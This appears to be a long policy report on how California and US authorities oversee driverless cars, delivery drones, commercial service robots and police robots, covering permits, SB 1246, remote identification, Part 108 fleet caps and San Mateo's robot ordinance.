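The DMV can now restrict a company's driverless cars without suspending the company. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, or require a person in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In August 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet, but it could now order such a cut. The company may demand a hearing, and the DMV lifts the restriction once the company has shown that it has solved the problem.

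The rules also create something close to an operator's licence for teleoperation. A "remote driver", who steers or brakes a car from a distance, needs an individual permit from the DMV, three years with a valid driving licence, a nearly clean record and training for the specific task. A "remote assistant" can only give the car guidance or a new goal, such as a different route. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too, but the final rules require only training and a valid driving licence.

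### What SB 1246 adds

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its requirements start on 1 July 2028. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argues for the law on behalf of California's cities. Companies had no duty to send anyone when a car crashed or blocked a road, so firefighters and police might have to deal with it themselves.

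The law requires each company to have "local incident technicians", people who can go to a stranded car and drive or tow it away. The company must dispatch one immediately after a crash or stoppage that blocks traffic, or when an emergency official or 911 dispatcher asks for one. According to GovBuddy's text of *SB 1246* (2026), the DMV must publish guidelines on how fast technicians should arrive that account for distance, traffic and local fleet size. Companies will report their response times every quarter, and the DMV will publish each company's figures.

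The law also has a separate rule for fleet failures. It applies when a problem with shared software, communications or navigation stops a substantial number of a company's cars in one area, or seems likely to, and this could endanger traffic or delay emergency crews. The company must then immediately tell the local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. In a blackout like San Francisco's, dispatchers could use this information to send ambulances around the blocked streets. The rule would help less if the company had lost contact with its cars.

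Dave Cortese, the senator who wrote the bill, wanted stricter rules than those that passed. His office's page *No Driver, No Oversight?* lists as one aim ending "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". An early version of the bill required at least one remote worker for every three cars. In May, a Senate committee relaxed this to one for every five, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The final law has no ratio. A 10-minute deadline for technicians was changed to a 20-minute target and then left to future DMV guidelines.

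For a fleet of 900 cars, the first version would have meant 300 people on duty and the second 180. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignored how often cars actually need help and lumped people who steer cars together with people who advise them. The objection is fair on a normal day, but a ratio would have guaranteed some spare staff for a bad day. The law instead requires enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous remote sessions the company predicts in its own planning, and enough staff to answer every request immediately. A company that didn't anticipate a citywide power cut would plan for too few sessions. The staffing duty also lapses if the mobile network fails for reasons outside the company's control, which can easily happen in a power cut.

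Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a driving licence valid in California. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* applied the same rule to remote assistants. The final version does not, even though its preamble states that people who provide "remote input" must be in the country to avoid signal delays. Engadget reports that Waymo's remote workers, who guide its cars when they get stuck, live in other countries. If they only give guidance, they are assistants and can stay abroad.

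Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician or report a fleet failure, and up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes. They keep the money. But the 30 minutes start only when an official asks for a technician, and courts may consider circumstances the company couldn't control. An ambulance crew can't wait 30 minutes, so the penalty is more likely to make companies hire technicians than to help anyone during a particular emergency.

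### Whether driverless cars crash less

The evidence on crashes is much better than the evidence on permits. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers. They counted crashes that Waymo's cars had with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. For human drivers, they used police crash records from the same areas, adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives and for injury crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer with serious injuries. Crashes with serious injuries are rare, so the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 99%.

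The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made a different comparison, published in 2024, using liability claims, which leave out most crashes in which someone else was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have led to about 26. Waymo's cars also led to 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have.

Waymo employees took part in both studies, which is a reason for caution. Still, companies must report serious crashes to NHTSA, so Waymo could not easily have left many out. Modest errors in the benchmark also could not explain such large differences. These cars probably injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The finding applies only to Waymo's system on the roads the company has chosen, and other companies could do much worse. It also leaves out the harm that SB 1246 addresses, because blocking an ambulance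 without hitting it does not count as a crash.

Neither study can separate the effect of permits from that of the technology. Many of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, and Arizona has no staged permits like California's. Waymo's crash rate there is also well below that of human drivers, which suggests that a careful company can achieve a low rate without staged permits. But permits are partly meant to keep careless companies off the road, and a study of Waymo's cars alone can't measure that effect. Waymo may also design its software to satisfy its strictest regulator and then use it everywhere, in which case Arizona benefits from California's rules. A fair test would need several companies, each running the same software under different rules on similar streets, and comparable records of crashes and stoppages in each state.

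### Texas

Texas regulated driverless cars less strictly than California. A 2017 law allowed them on public roads if they were registered and insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic laws. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Companies did not need a driverless permit or a set number of test miles. In 2025 the legislature voted to require state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. The Texas DMV can suspend this authorisation, but companies qualify for it mainly through written statements about their own cars.

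Tesla opened taxi services in Texas and California in the summer of 2025. Its Austin service began with an employee in the passenger seat, but its San Francisco area service kept someone in the driver's seat because Tesla had no permit to operate there without a driver. The states differed more on freight, where Sidley notes that driverless trucking advanced significantly in states such as Texas while California banned heavy driverless trucks. California's rules of April 2026 ended that ban. Texas got the technology earlier, but no good study shows whether this has made its residents less safe.

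In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district used cameras on its buses to find that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children were boarding. Waymo declined and changed its software, but the district recorded more violations afterwards. In December, with a federal investigation under way, the company recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. The district had monitored the cars well but had no power to stop them. Under California's 2026 rules, the state's DMV could order a company to keep its cars off the road during those hours, but a school district would have to persuade the DMV to do so.

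## US drone rules: registration, remote identification and limits on fleets

Much of the US drone system provides for watching drones but not for stopping them, the same gap Austin's school district faced with driverless cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, registers drones, tests their pilots, makes most drones broadcast their position and closes some airspace to them. Private companies increasingly keep delivery drones out of each other's way. Unlike California's driverless car permits, rules proposed by the FAA would limit how many drones a company can run before it faces stricter scrutiny.

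### Five layers

The first layer is registration. Anyone who flies drones for work must register each one with the FAA. People who fly for fun register once and put the same number on all their drones, except those under 250 grams, which are exempt. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) reports more than 800,000 registered drones. The FAA holds the owners' names and addresses, but an unregistered drone can still take off, so officials can usually only fine its owner afterwards.

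Pilots who fly for work must also pass a written test on airspace, weather and the rules, and a background check by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). They don't have to show that they can fly. The FAA keeps their records and can suspend or revoke their certificates. The standard rules also require pilots to keep the drone in sight and to fly only one at a time. The FAA can waive either limit.

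A drone with remote identification broadcasts its serial number, position, height and speed about once a second, along with the position of its control station. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can read the signal, but only the FAA can match the serial number to the registered owner. The system keeps no central record of the signals, so it has no trace of a flight if nobody received the drone's signal. A drone with built-in remote identification must test the equipment at start-up and be unable to take off if the equipment has failed, but the signal doesn't let anyone control the drone in flight.

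The FAA also decides which airspace to restrict. Near airports, pilots need permission, which they can often get within seconds through private companies' apps. The FAA closes other areas temporarily, for example around wildfires. In 2026 it proposed restrictions near certain fixed sites, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Invites Comments on Drone Package Delivery's Environmental Footprint* reports that the public could comment until 5 August. The FAA can refuse permission, but it cannot remotely block a drone from entering restricted airspace. Some federal agencies may jam or seize a threatening drone, and in December 2025 Congress extended that power to trained state and local police.

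Traffic services are the newest part of the system. Each operator's software shares its planned routes before take-off, and if two routes conflict, one flight waits or takes another route. Operators and service companies hold this data. In 2024 the FAA let two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, use this method to fly in the same airspace around Dallas. *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* says the FAA expects most drone deliveries to use such services eventually.

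### One delivery flight

Under today's rules, a company that wants to deliver pizza by drone in a Dallas suburb needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules that also cover charter airlines. Before issuing one, the FAA must find that the company "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". The company also needs exemptions from rules written for aircraft with people on board, and approval for the area where it will fly.

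When the order comes in, the company's software plans a route around any closed airspace and sends the route to the traffic service. Another company's drone will cross the route, so the software delays take-off by 40 seconds. A certified pilot in the company's control room, who has FAA permission to supervise several drones at once, approves the flight. The drone passes its start-up test and starts broadcasting.

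Halfway there, a woman sees the drone over her garden, thinks it is filming her and calls the police. The officer's phone shows the drone's serial number and the position of its control station, which may be an office in another state. If the officer doesn't recognise the company, the officer has to ask the FAA who owns the drone, which will probably be back at its base before the answer arrives. During the flight, the people best placed to bring the drone down safely all work for the company. The FAA could later fine the company or suspend its certificate.

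### Remote identification in practice

Compliance with remote identification is hard to measure because a receiver picks up only the drones that comply. Researchers would have to detect drones another way, such as by radar, and exclude the exempt ones. There seems to be no reliable national figure. The FAA delayed enforcement from September 2023 to March 2024 because many owners couldn't get add-on modules in time. Other owners complied with almost no effort because DJI, the Chinese company that made most of the drones Americans flew, switched on the broadcasts through software updates.

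By June 2024, the FAA required hundreds of thousands of people to broadcast their positions when flying drones, but most police could make little use of the information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that month that the state, local and tribal police it interviewed knew little about remote identification or how to use it. The FAA was working on a system to give police the registration details behind a signal, but had no plan or timetable for releasing it. The auditors recommended that it make one.

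Penalties were also rare. In August 2024 the FAA announced proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people for breaking various drone rules over about 20 months.

In late 2024, people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones night after night. The FBI received more than 5,000 reports, of which about 100 produced leads. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Remote identification could help officers recognise a compliant drone, but they couldn't tell whether a light without a signal was an illegal drone, an exempt drone or not a drone at all.

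Many drone owners object to broadcasting the pilot's position. Unlike a car's number plate, the signal reveals to strangers where the pilot is standing. A pilot working alone with expensive equipment may fear robbery, and a journalist filming a protest may not want the crowd or the police to find her. RaceDayQuads, a shop for drone racers, and its owner challenged the rule in court as an unconstitutional search.

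The FAA answered that police need to find the pilot quickly if a drone is endangering people. The signal doesn't include the pilot's name, and the public can't look it up in the register. The FAA had also dropped its plan to make drones send their data over the internet to service companies, which could have built a record of everyone's flights. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that people generally fly drones in the open and can't expect their location during a flight to stay private. The court didn't rule out later challenges to how the government uses the data.

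The FAA's answer is reasonable for a brief flight in a park, but weaker if someone sets up receivers across a city and stores every signal. The pilot's name is also less protected than it was. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to give federal, state and local agencies automated, real-time access to the personal details linked to the signals. This would help the officer in the pizza example, but also an officer who wanted to list the people filming a protest by drone. Dropping the internet connection had a drawback too, because the 2024 audit found that a local broadcast doesn't supply the live, networked data that traffic services need.

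The privacy group EPIC argues that neither Congress nor the FAA has adequately protected people on the ground from aerial surveillance. Remote identification can help them learn whose drone flew over them, but it doesn't show whether the camera was on.

### DJI removes its flight locks

For years, DJI's software was the strongest barrier to flying drones near many airports. In January 2015 one of the company's drones crashed on the White House lawn, and within days DJI issued an update that prevented its drones from flying over central Washington. It later developed a worldwide map of restricted zones. In the most sensitive zones, a DJI drone could not take off until the company unlocked it, even if the pilot had the FAA's permission.

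On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that it was removing these locks in the United States. Its app would instead show the FAA's restricted areas and warn the pilot, who could dismiss the warning and fly on. The FAA had never required the locks, so DJI could remove them without the agency's approval.

DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible for a flight, so the operator should decide. Under the old arrangement, a fire crew with permission to fly near an airport might have to wait for a private company to unlock the crew's drone. DJI's map could also differ from the FAA's. The locks also give the company that controls them a good deal of power, since it could use them not only to protect the White House but also to block flights over a factory whose pollution it did not want filmed. DJI said that remote identification, introduced after the locks, now gave the authorities the means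 to enforce the rules.

Brendan Schulman, who had been DJI's head of policy, criticised the decision and said there was substantial evidence that the locks had made flying safer. Most people who fly near an airport probably don't intend any harm. They may have just bought a drone and know nothing about airspace. A lock stops them before take-off, whereas remote identification at best helps the police find them afterwards. The audit had found months earlier that many police forces didn't know how to use remote identification. The locks did less against determined attackers, who could modify the drone or buy another brand.

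The case for using the locks against careless pilots seems stronger. The FAA could have kept most of the benefit by requiring locks on every brand of drone, supplying the map itself and having its own permissions release the locks automatically. Fire crews would not have had to ask DJI to unlock their drones, and DJI could not have withdrawn the protection on its own. But the government could then have blocked drone flights anywhere it liked, including over a protest.

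### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Companies that want to fly drones out of the pilot's sight currently need individual waivers, exemptions or air carrier approval. On 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) and the TSA proposed standing rules, known as Part 108. They would cover flights below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, and most drone deliveries would come under them.

Part 108 is not yet final. The FAA missed President Trump's early 2026 deadline, and in January it reopened comments on how aircraft should detect each other. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory review office has had the final rule since 10 July, and that the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, says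 what is already public is "very much what's coming". The proposal is therefore the best guide to the final text, although details such as the fleet limits could still change.

A company could apply for either a permit or a certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes permits as suited to lower-risk operations, and the agency could issue them promptly. Before issuing a certificate, the FAA would thoroughly review the planned flights. The company would need an approved training programme and a safety management system, a formal way of finding and reducing hazards across the whole business. In both cases, the FAA would have to approve the area where the drones fly. A delivery company with a permit could carry packages over suburbs, using drones of up to 55 pounds, but would need a certificate to fly over denser parts of a city.

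The proposal replaces the certified pilot with two named positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a "corporate responsibility model", because the main duty falls on the company.

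This makes some sense when software does the flying, since nobody can steer fifty drones by hand. But it also removes a small check on the company. A pilot whose certificate is at risk has a reason to refuse a dangerous order, and she can still find work elsewhere if she is fired for refusing. A flight coordinator would risk less by obeying the order and would have a harder time finding another job after refusing it.

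Supervisors, coordinators and some other staff would have to pass a TSA check, which may cover watchlists, immigration status and a fingerprint search for criminal records. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* adds that delivery companies would need a TSA security programme before they could start operating, even if they had only a permit. All operators would have to protect their networks against intruders. These measures mainly target outsiders and staff with a bad record, and would do little to stop a supervisor with a clean record from misusing the fleet, whether on her own initiative or on the owner's orders.

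The company would also have to record each flight's path, purpose and times, and the names of the staff assigned to it. It would have to tell the FAA about any break-in to its networks and any security breach that made it lose control of a drone. An investigator could use these records to learn who was in charge of a flight, but the company would hold most of them, as Cruise held the video of its crash.

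The FAA would certify the traffic services, including those that compare routes before take-off and those that check whether drones stay on them. A drone company could act as its own service provider, which might suit a firm working alone in the countryside, but the same company would then both command and monitor the fleet.

Part 108 would also change who gives way. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in many places crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones. NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, wants every aircraft to carry a device that makes it detectable, and suggests small portable ones.

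### The cap on fleets

A delivery company with a permit could run at most 100 active drones. The law firm DLA Piper lists a limit of 50 for demonstrations, 25 for surveying and for "civic interest" work under a government contract, 10 for training and one for recreation. It gives a limit of 10 for farming, but another law firm, Pillsbury, gives 25. Flight tests have no limit.

A company that wanted to exceed the cap on fleet size for deliveries, farming, surveying or civic work could apply for a certificate, which would involve closer scrutiny. The FAA would not issue certificates for demonstrations, training or recreation, so fleets for those uses could not exceed their caps under Part 108.

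The FAA says its purpose is to match oversight to risk, and it lists fleet size alongside a drone's size, weight and speed as a factor that can make an operation higher-risk. It does not present the cap as a way to keep one person from commanding too many machines. The FAA would decide case by case, separately from the cap, how many drones each coordinator may handle. According to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones in some settings.

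Critics quoted in Autonomy Global's *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff?* call the 100-drone limit arbitrary and doubt that fleet size measures complexity well. They have a point about ordinary accidents. A company with 100 drones that each make 30 trips a day flies 3,000 times daily, while one with 150 drones that each make 10 trips flies 1,500 times. If one flight in 100,000 ends in a crash, the first company will crash a drone about every 33 days and the second about every 67, yet only the second would need a certificate. A limit on daily flights would track this risk better, and the FAA would already ask operators roughly how many flights they plan.

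Fleet size is a better measure of dangers from a common source. A faulty update, a stolen password or an order from a malicious owner can affect all 150 drones at once, however few trips they normally make. The cap therefore limits how much harm one person could do with a permit, even though the FAA chose it for other reasons.

The effect of a fleet cap depends on which drones count toward it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, explains that "active aircraft" would mean drones in use that the operator has listed on its permit application. It suggests that operators might do better if they could draw on a larger pool of registered drones. A company could then replace a broken drone without amending its list, but an inspector checking the cap would need live flight data instead of a list and a count of the drones. The final rule will also need to count related companies together,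 or an owner could avoid the cap by setting up five subsidiaries with 100 drones each.

Small firms worry most about growing from 100 drones to 101, because they would then need the safety system, the training programme and the longer review. A large company can spread the cost of these requirements over thousands of drones. The cap might therefore stop small fleets from growing while large ones continue to expand. Meachum said the transportation secretary did not want to protect established companies, but a single threshold tends to protect them. Several smaller steps would probably protect them less.

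The proposal would require better management of fleets above the threshold, but it wouldn't divide command of them. A company with a certificate and 5,000 drones would need trained staff, vetted supervisors and a plan for cyber-attacks. It could still order all 5,000 to the same place without approval from anyone outside the company.

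## Local permission in California: San Mateo's robot permits and San Francisco's police robots

The limits on drone fleets come from a federal agency because the federal government controls the airspace. On the ground, a California county or city can often decide which machines businesses may use. Since 29 October 2026, restaurants in parts of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, have needed a permit to have a robot carry plates to customers. In 2022, a state law required San Francisco's elected supervisors to vote on whether the police could use a robot to kill someone. They voted to allow it, then banned it a week later.

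### Which robots need a permit

San Mateo County's ordinance defines a robot as any untethered machine that is at least partly autonomous and "mimics, replaces, or supplements human movement or activity", according to *The Future Is Here! If You Want To Deploy A Commercial Robot* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis. A wheeled cart that brings food to tables qualifies, and on a plain reading so does a self-driving floor scrubber in a supermarket. The ordinance applies only to robots that work at establishments that sell goods or services and serve the public. It exempts stationary kiosks, machines that follow a fixed path, personal-use toys under 30 pounds and robots that work only in private homes.

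These exemptions have some odd results. A robot arm bolted to a counter probably needs no permit, even if it hands customers hot coffee. When the county's Board of Supervisors first voted on the ordinance in September, TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) described it as covering spaces open to workers or the public, which would have included warehouses. Under Jackson Lewis's definition, robots in a warehouse that never serves customers seem to need no permit. Yet Julie Lind of the county's labour council told KQED that she already sees trials of humanoids in warehouse work.

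If a teleoperator controlled a robot's every movement, its owner could argue that the robot was not even "partly autonomous" and needed no permit. That would be hard to argue for a humanoid, which at least has to keep its own balance.

A business needs a permit for each robot at each location and must renew it every year. One application can cover several robots. The business must get a new or updated permit before it adds a robot or moves one to an address not on the permit. If businesses comply, the county will have a current list of which models are used where.

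The ordinance doesn't seem to limit how many robots a business may run, although other Californian cities have considered or set limits. In 2017 San Francisco allowed at most three sidewalk delivery robots per company and nine across the city, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *San Francisco to robots* (2017). The permits were for testing only, and the robots had to stay in industrial areas, move no faster than 3 mph and have a human monitor. San José has drafted a looser scheme with no fixed limit, though the city could withhold permits if it thought there were too many robots, according to World Journal's *聖荷西提新草案 規管送餐機器人*, a Chinese-language news report. Two companies were running a total of 35 robots there. These cities wanted to keep pavements and bike lanes usable, but a cap would also restrain any one company's fleet, as with drones.

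### Two serving robots in a restaurant

Suppose a restaurant in North Fair Oaks, an unincorporated community beside Redwood City, wants two wheeled robots to carry food. The owner can list both on one application. She names the maker and model, and attaches any recall notices, logs of incidents and malfunctions, and third-party safety audits. New robots have no history of their own, so she will probably need the maker's help with much of this.

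She must also explain how her staff can shut each robot down by hand in an emergency, and how she will keep paths clear for disabled customers. Other plans and certificates cover food safety, batteries, insurance and customers' privacy. The privacy documents matter because a serving robot that navigates by camera may also film the people at the tables.

The robots will take over the work of one employee, a food runner who earns $800 a week. The owner therefore has to assess the economic impact and commit to a binding plan that includes at least one of three options. She can move the runner to an equivalent job at the same pay or more and keep him for at least six months. That would cost about $20,800 in wages, but she would get his work in return. She can give him 60 days' written notice and at least four weeks' severance pay, or $3,200. Or she can pay the county an "automation impact fee",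 which will support services that help people find new work.

The owner makes this choice, not the runner, so a lot depends on the fee, which the county has to set and publish. If the fee were $1,000, she would save money by paying it, and the runner would then have no right under the ordinance to notice or severance. The fee would have to be higher than severance to make the other options attractive. She might also avoid all three by waiting for him to resign, since restaurant staff often leave and it would be hard to show that a robot had displaced someone who left voluntarily. A new restaurant that opened with robots would have no displaced workers.

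At least one trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever the robots operate in an area open to customers. The shift manager could probably do this alongside her other duties.

If one of the robots spills hot soup on a customer's arm, the owner must stop using that robot immediately and report the accident to the county's Code Compliance office within five business days. She must also report any incident to which a safety professional, such as a firefighter, responds. She has to keep a public log of complaints, store her permit records for three years after the permit expires and let inspectors in on reasonable notice. If she breaks the rules, the National Law Review lists fines, suspension or loss of the permit, and possibly criminal consequences.

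The other robot has the same software, but she could apparently keep using it, because the duty to stop applies to a robot that has hurt someone or taken part in a dangerous incident. Another restaurant with the same model could also keep using it, and might not hear about the accident for a week or more. If the software caused the spill, the next one could happen anywhere that uses it. The county could reduce this risk by requiring same-day reports and warning every permit holder with that model, whom it could easily find on its own list.

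Software updates expose a similar weakness. The owner must report a material change in how a robot operates within five business days of discovering it, but an over-the-air update could make both robots faster overnight, and she might not notice for a month. Even if she noticed the next morning, she would be reporting a change the maker had already made. San Mateo's permits bind the restaurant, whereas California's driverless car permits bind the company that makes the self-driving system.

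### How the August resolution became an ordinance

Ray Mueller, the supervisor behind the ordinance, first wanted to regulate humanoid robots. Cartwright's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* reports that he got the idea from discussions about AI and jobs and from news of humanoids at work in Asia. "They're on their way here," Mueller said. On 11 August 2026 the board unanimously passed his resolution directing county staff to draft an ordinance. It approved the draft 4–0 on 15 September, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). TechSpot says the ordinance would take effect 30 days after final adoption, so the board probably adopted it around 29 September.

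The rules changed a good deal in those seven weeks. The ordinance no longer depends on a robot's shape, which avoids arguments about whether a machine with a head and two arms on a wheeled base counts as humanoid. It also now covers the serving carts that restaurants are more likely to buy. Mueller had wanted a trained person on site to supervise permitted robots at all times, but the ordinance requires this only in areas open to customers or the public. A robot can therefore wash dishes in a back kitchen without a trained supervisor in the building.

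In August, Mueller wanted applicants to show that their robots had no active recalls and no pattern of catastrophic failure. Jackson Lewis' summary mentions only a duty to submit recall notices and records of malfunctions. If that is all the ordinance requires, officials will have to decide for themselves whether a bad record should disqualify a robot.

The ordinance is stricter on jobs than the plan. Mueller had talked about collecting data on layoffs, not about guardrails, but the ordinance's duty to pay severance or find someone another job is a guardrail.

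### Batteries, accountability and data on jobs

Supporters talked most about fires. When a lithium-ion battery overheats, it can enter "thermal runaway", in which the heat from one damaged cell sets off the next. Richard Seguine, a spokesman for the firefighters' union, told the board that battery fires burn hotter than ordinary ones, release more toxins and require specialised equipment. Mueller wants permit fees to pay for that equipment so that local taxpayers don't have to.

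The danger of battery fires is real, but other devices share it. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026), Mueller illustrates the increase in battery fires with e-bikes, laptops and cars. A restaurant doesn't need a robot permit for the e-bikes its delivery riders charge in the storeroom, even if their batteries are just as large. The fire risk is at least as good a reason to regulate all large batteries in crowded buildings as it is to regulate robots. Mueller's worry that a robot could block people during an evacuation is more specific to robots, and the requirements for clear paths and manual shutdown address it directly.

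Lind asked who is accountable when something goes wrong. The permit partly settles this by naming one business as responsible for each robot at each address. An injured customer can go to that business first, even if a platform owns the robot, a foreign company made it and someone in another state was operating it.

Mueller hopes to learn from the permits whether robots cause layoffs and how fast businesses are adopting them. "Data like that is like gold to public agencies," he told KQED. He also expects lost service jobs to increase demand for the county's social services while reducing the taxes that pay for them. But each business will write its own economic assessment before the robot starts work, and a restaurant owner has a reason to predict few job losses. The county would learn more if it compared the predictions with payroll records a year later.

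### Objections to the permits

The ordinance applies only in San Mateo County's unincorporated areas, the land outside its 20 cities and towns, where fewer than one in ten county residents live. If the North Fair Oaks restaurant moved a few streets into Redwood City, it would need no robot permit from the county. San Francisco's airport is also on unincorporated land in the county, but San Francisco owns and runs it, so it is unclear whether the county could enforce the ordinance on the airport's shops and restaurants.

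In a territory this small, a few dozen permits would provide little evidence of how robots affect jobs, and no maker will redesign a robot for so few customers. The ordinance may matter more as a model for other places. Mueller expects the state or federal government to regulate humanoids eventually, and says the county should lead in the meantime. A state law could also override the county's rules. California already decides where driverless taxis may run, so San Mateo's supervisors could only support a bill for more local control, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reports. In September 2026 San Diego's council passed a resolution asking for the same thing, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026).

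A second objection is cost, which weighs most on small businesses, as it does with other licences. The third-party audit could be the most expensive item if each restaurant had to arrange its own, but each would pay little if the county accepted one audit per model and the maker shared it with every customer.

Ken Goldberg doubts that practical humanoids are near, but he told KQED that it was not a bad idea to start thinking about legislation. His doubts are less of a reason to delay the county's ordinance because it covers wheeled serving robots, which can already do a useful job. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group Pause AI, welcomed the county's effort but told ABC7 San Francisco that it is hard to anticipate what could go wrong, which is why her group wants to pause the development of the most advanced AI. The incident reports are a more modest response to the same difficulty, because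 officials can learn from them about failures that nobody foresaw.

The supervisor rule could burden remotely operated services most. Tau Robotics' remotely supervised cleaning robot costs $30 an hour. If a shop in the county hired one during opening hours, a trained shop assistant could act as supervisor at little extra cost. After closing time, the shop might have to pay someone to stay, if an empty shop floor still counts as an area open to customers. Paying that person $25 an hour would raise the cost of cleaning from $30 to $55 an hour, and they could do the cleaning without the robot. The ordinance also requires a permit for each robot at each address, so a service that sent whichever robot was free would have to list every robot it might send.

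Unlike a remote worker, the person on site can see what is behind the robot and press the stop button when the connection fails. Her presence also helps protect against misuse of a whole fleet, although the supporters don't seem to have made that argument. If an intruder sent the same dangerous command to robots in a hundred restaurants, the supervisor in each restaurant could shut down the robots there, as long as the button worked without the network. A rule that places a person near every robot spreads the power to stop a fleet among many people, even when one company can still start it. The rule offers less protection against misuse by the restaurant's owner, because the owner employs the supervisor.

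The automation impact fee might face a legal challenge. Under California's constitution, a local charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of the regulation or service it pays for generally counts as a tax, and local taxes need voters' approval. A business could argue that the fee is a tax on robots. The county could answer that nobody has to pay it, because the ordinance offers two other options. In mid-November, about two weeks after the rules took effect, there seemed to be no public reports of such a challenge or of the county granting or refusing a permit. It is too early to know whether the permits prevent accidents.

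### The law that made San Francisco vote

San Mateo's supervisors also decide what equipment their sheriff may use. Under Assembly Bill 481, a California law that took effect in 2022, they review the sheriff's military equipment policy each year. They postponed the 2025 review by two weeks (County of San Mateo, 2025).

For decades, a federal programme had given local police surplus military equipment, including grenade launchers and armoured vehicles. David Chiu, then a member of the state Assembly, wrote the bill to give the public a say in what police acquire and how they use it. A police or sheriff's department must list its military equipment, write a policy on what it may do with each type, and publish the policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The elected body that oversees the department must approve the policy before the department may buy, borrow or use the equipment.

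The law's definition of military equipment includes remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones, armed or not, so even a robot that only inspects suspicious packages needs approval. The elected body may approve equipment only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy protects the public's safety and civil rights. Every year the department must report how it used the equipment and what complaints it received, and the elected body decides whether to renew its approval. The law doesn't cover the armed forces, which have their own rules on who may authorise a weapon.

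### What the police asked for

San Francisco's police had a dozen working ground robots, acquired between 2010 and 2017, which they used to examine bombs and to look into places where officers couldn't see well. They had never used one to deliver an explosive, but they wanted to keep that option. Police in Dallas had done so in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers.

The first drafts of the San Francisco police's robot policy didn't address using robots as force. Aaron Peskin, one of the city's 11 supervisors, added a sentence to bar the police from using robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed robots as a "deadly force option" when lives were in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other option they had. In the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill* (2022), the department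 said it had no plans to arm robots with guns, but wanted to be able to use explosive charges "to contact, incapacitate, or disorient" a violent or armed suspect when lives were at stake.

The supervisors made the wording stricter before they voted. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not subdue the suspect. The second option weakened the requirement, because it let officers use the robot without trying anything else. Only the chief, an assistant chief or the deputy chief for special operations could authorise its use. Any one of them could do so alone, so this was not multi-party authorisation. The robot's operator could in principle refuse, but would be refusing an order from one of the department's most senior officers.

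### Approval and reversal

On 29 November 2022, after more than two hours of debate, the board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. State law required the supervisors to vote before the police could use such equipment and allowed them to refuse, but Connie Chan, who voted in favour, said the law required them to approve its use.

Supporters of the policy mainly argued that a robot can reach a gunman without exposing an officer to his fire. Opponents said the policy would further militarise a police force that was already too aggressive towards poor and minority communities. The robot's advantage also makes killing someone with it harder to justify. Police usually shoot people who threaten an officer or someone nearby. If the officers are safely out of range, the suspect must be endangering other people, and the police may have time to negotiate while they prepare an explosive. A hostage might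 also be too close to the suspect for them to use it. Some cases meet all these conditions, as in Dallas, but they are rare.

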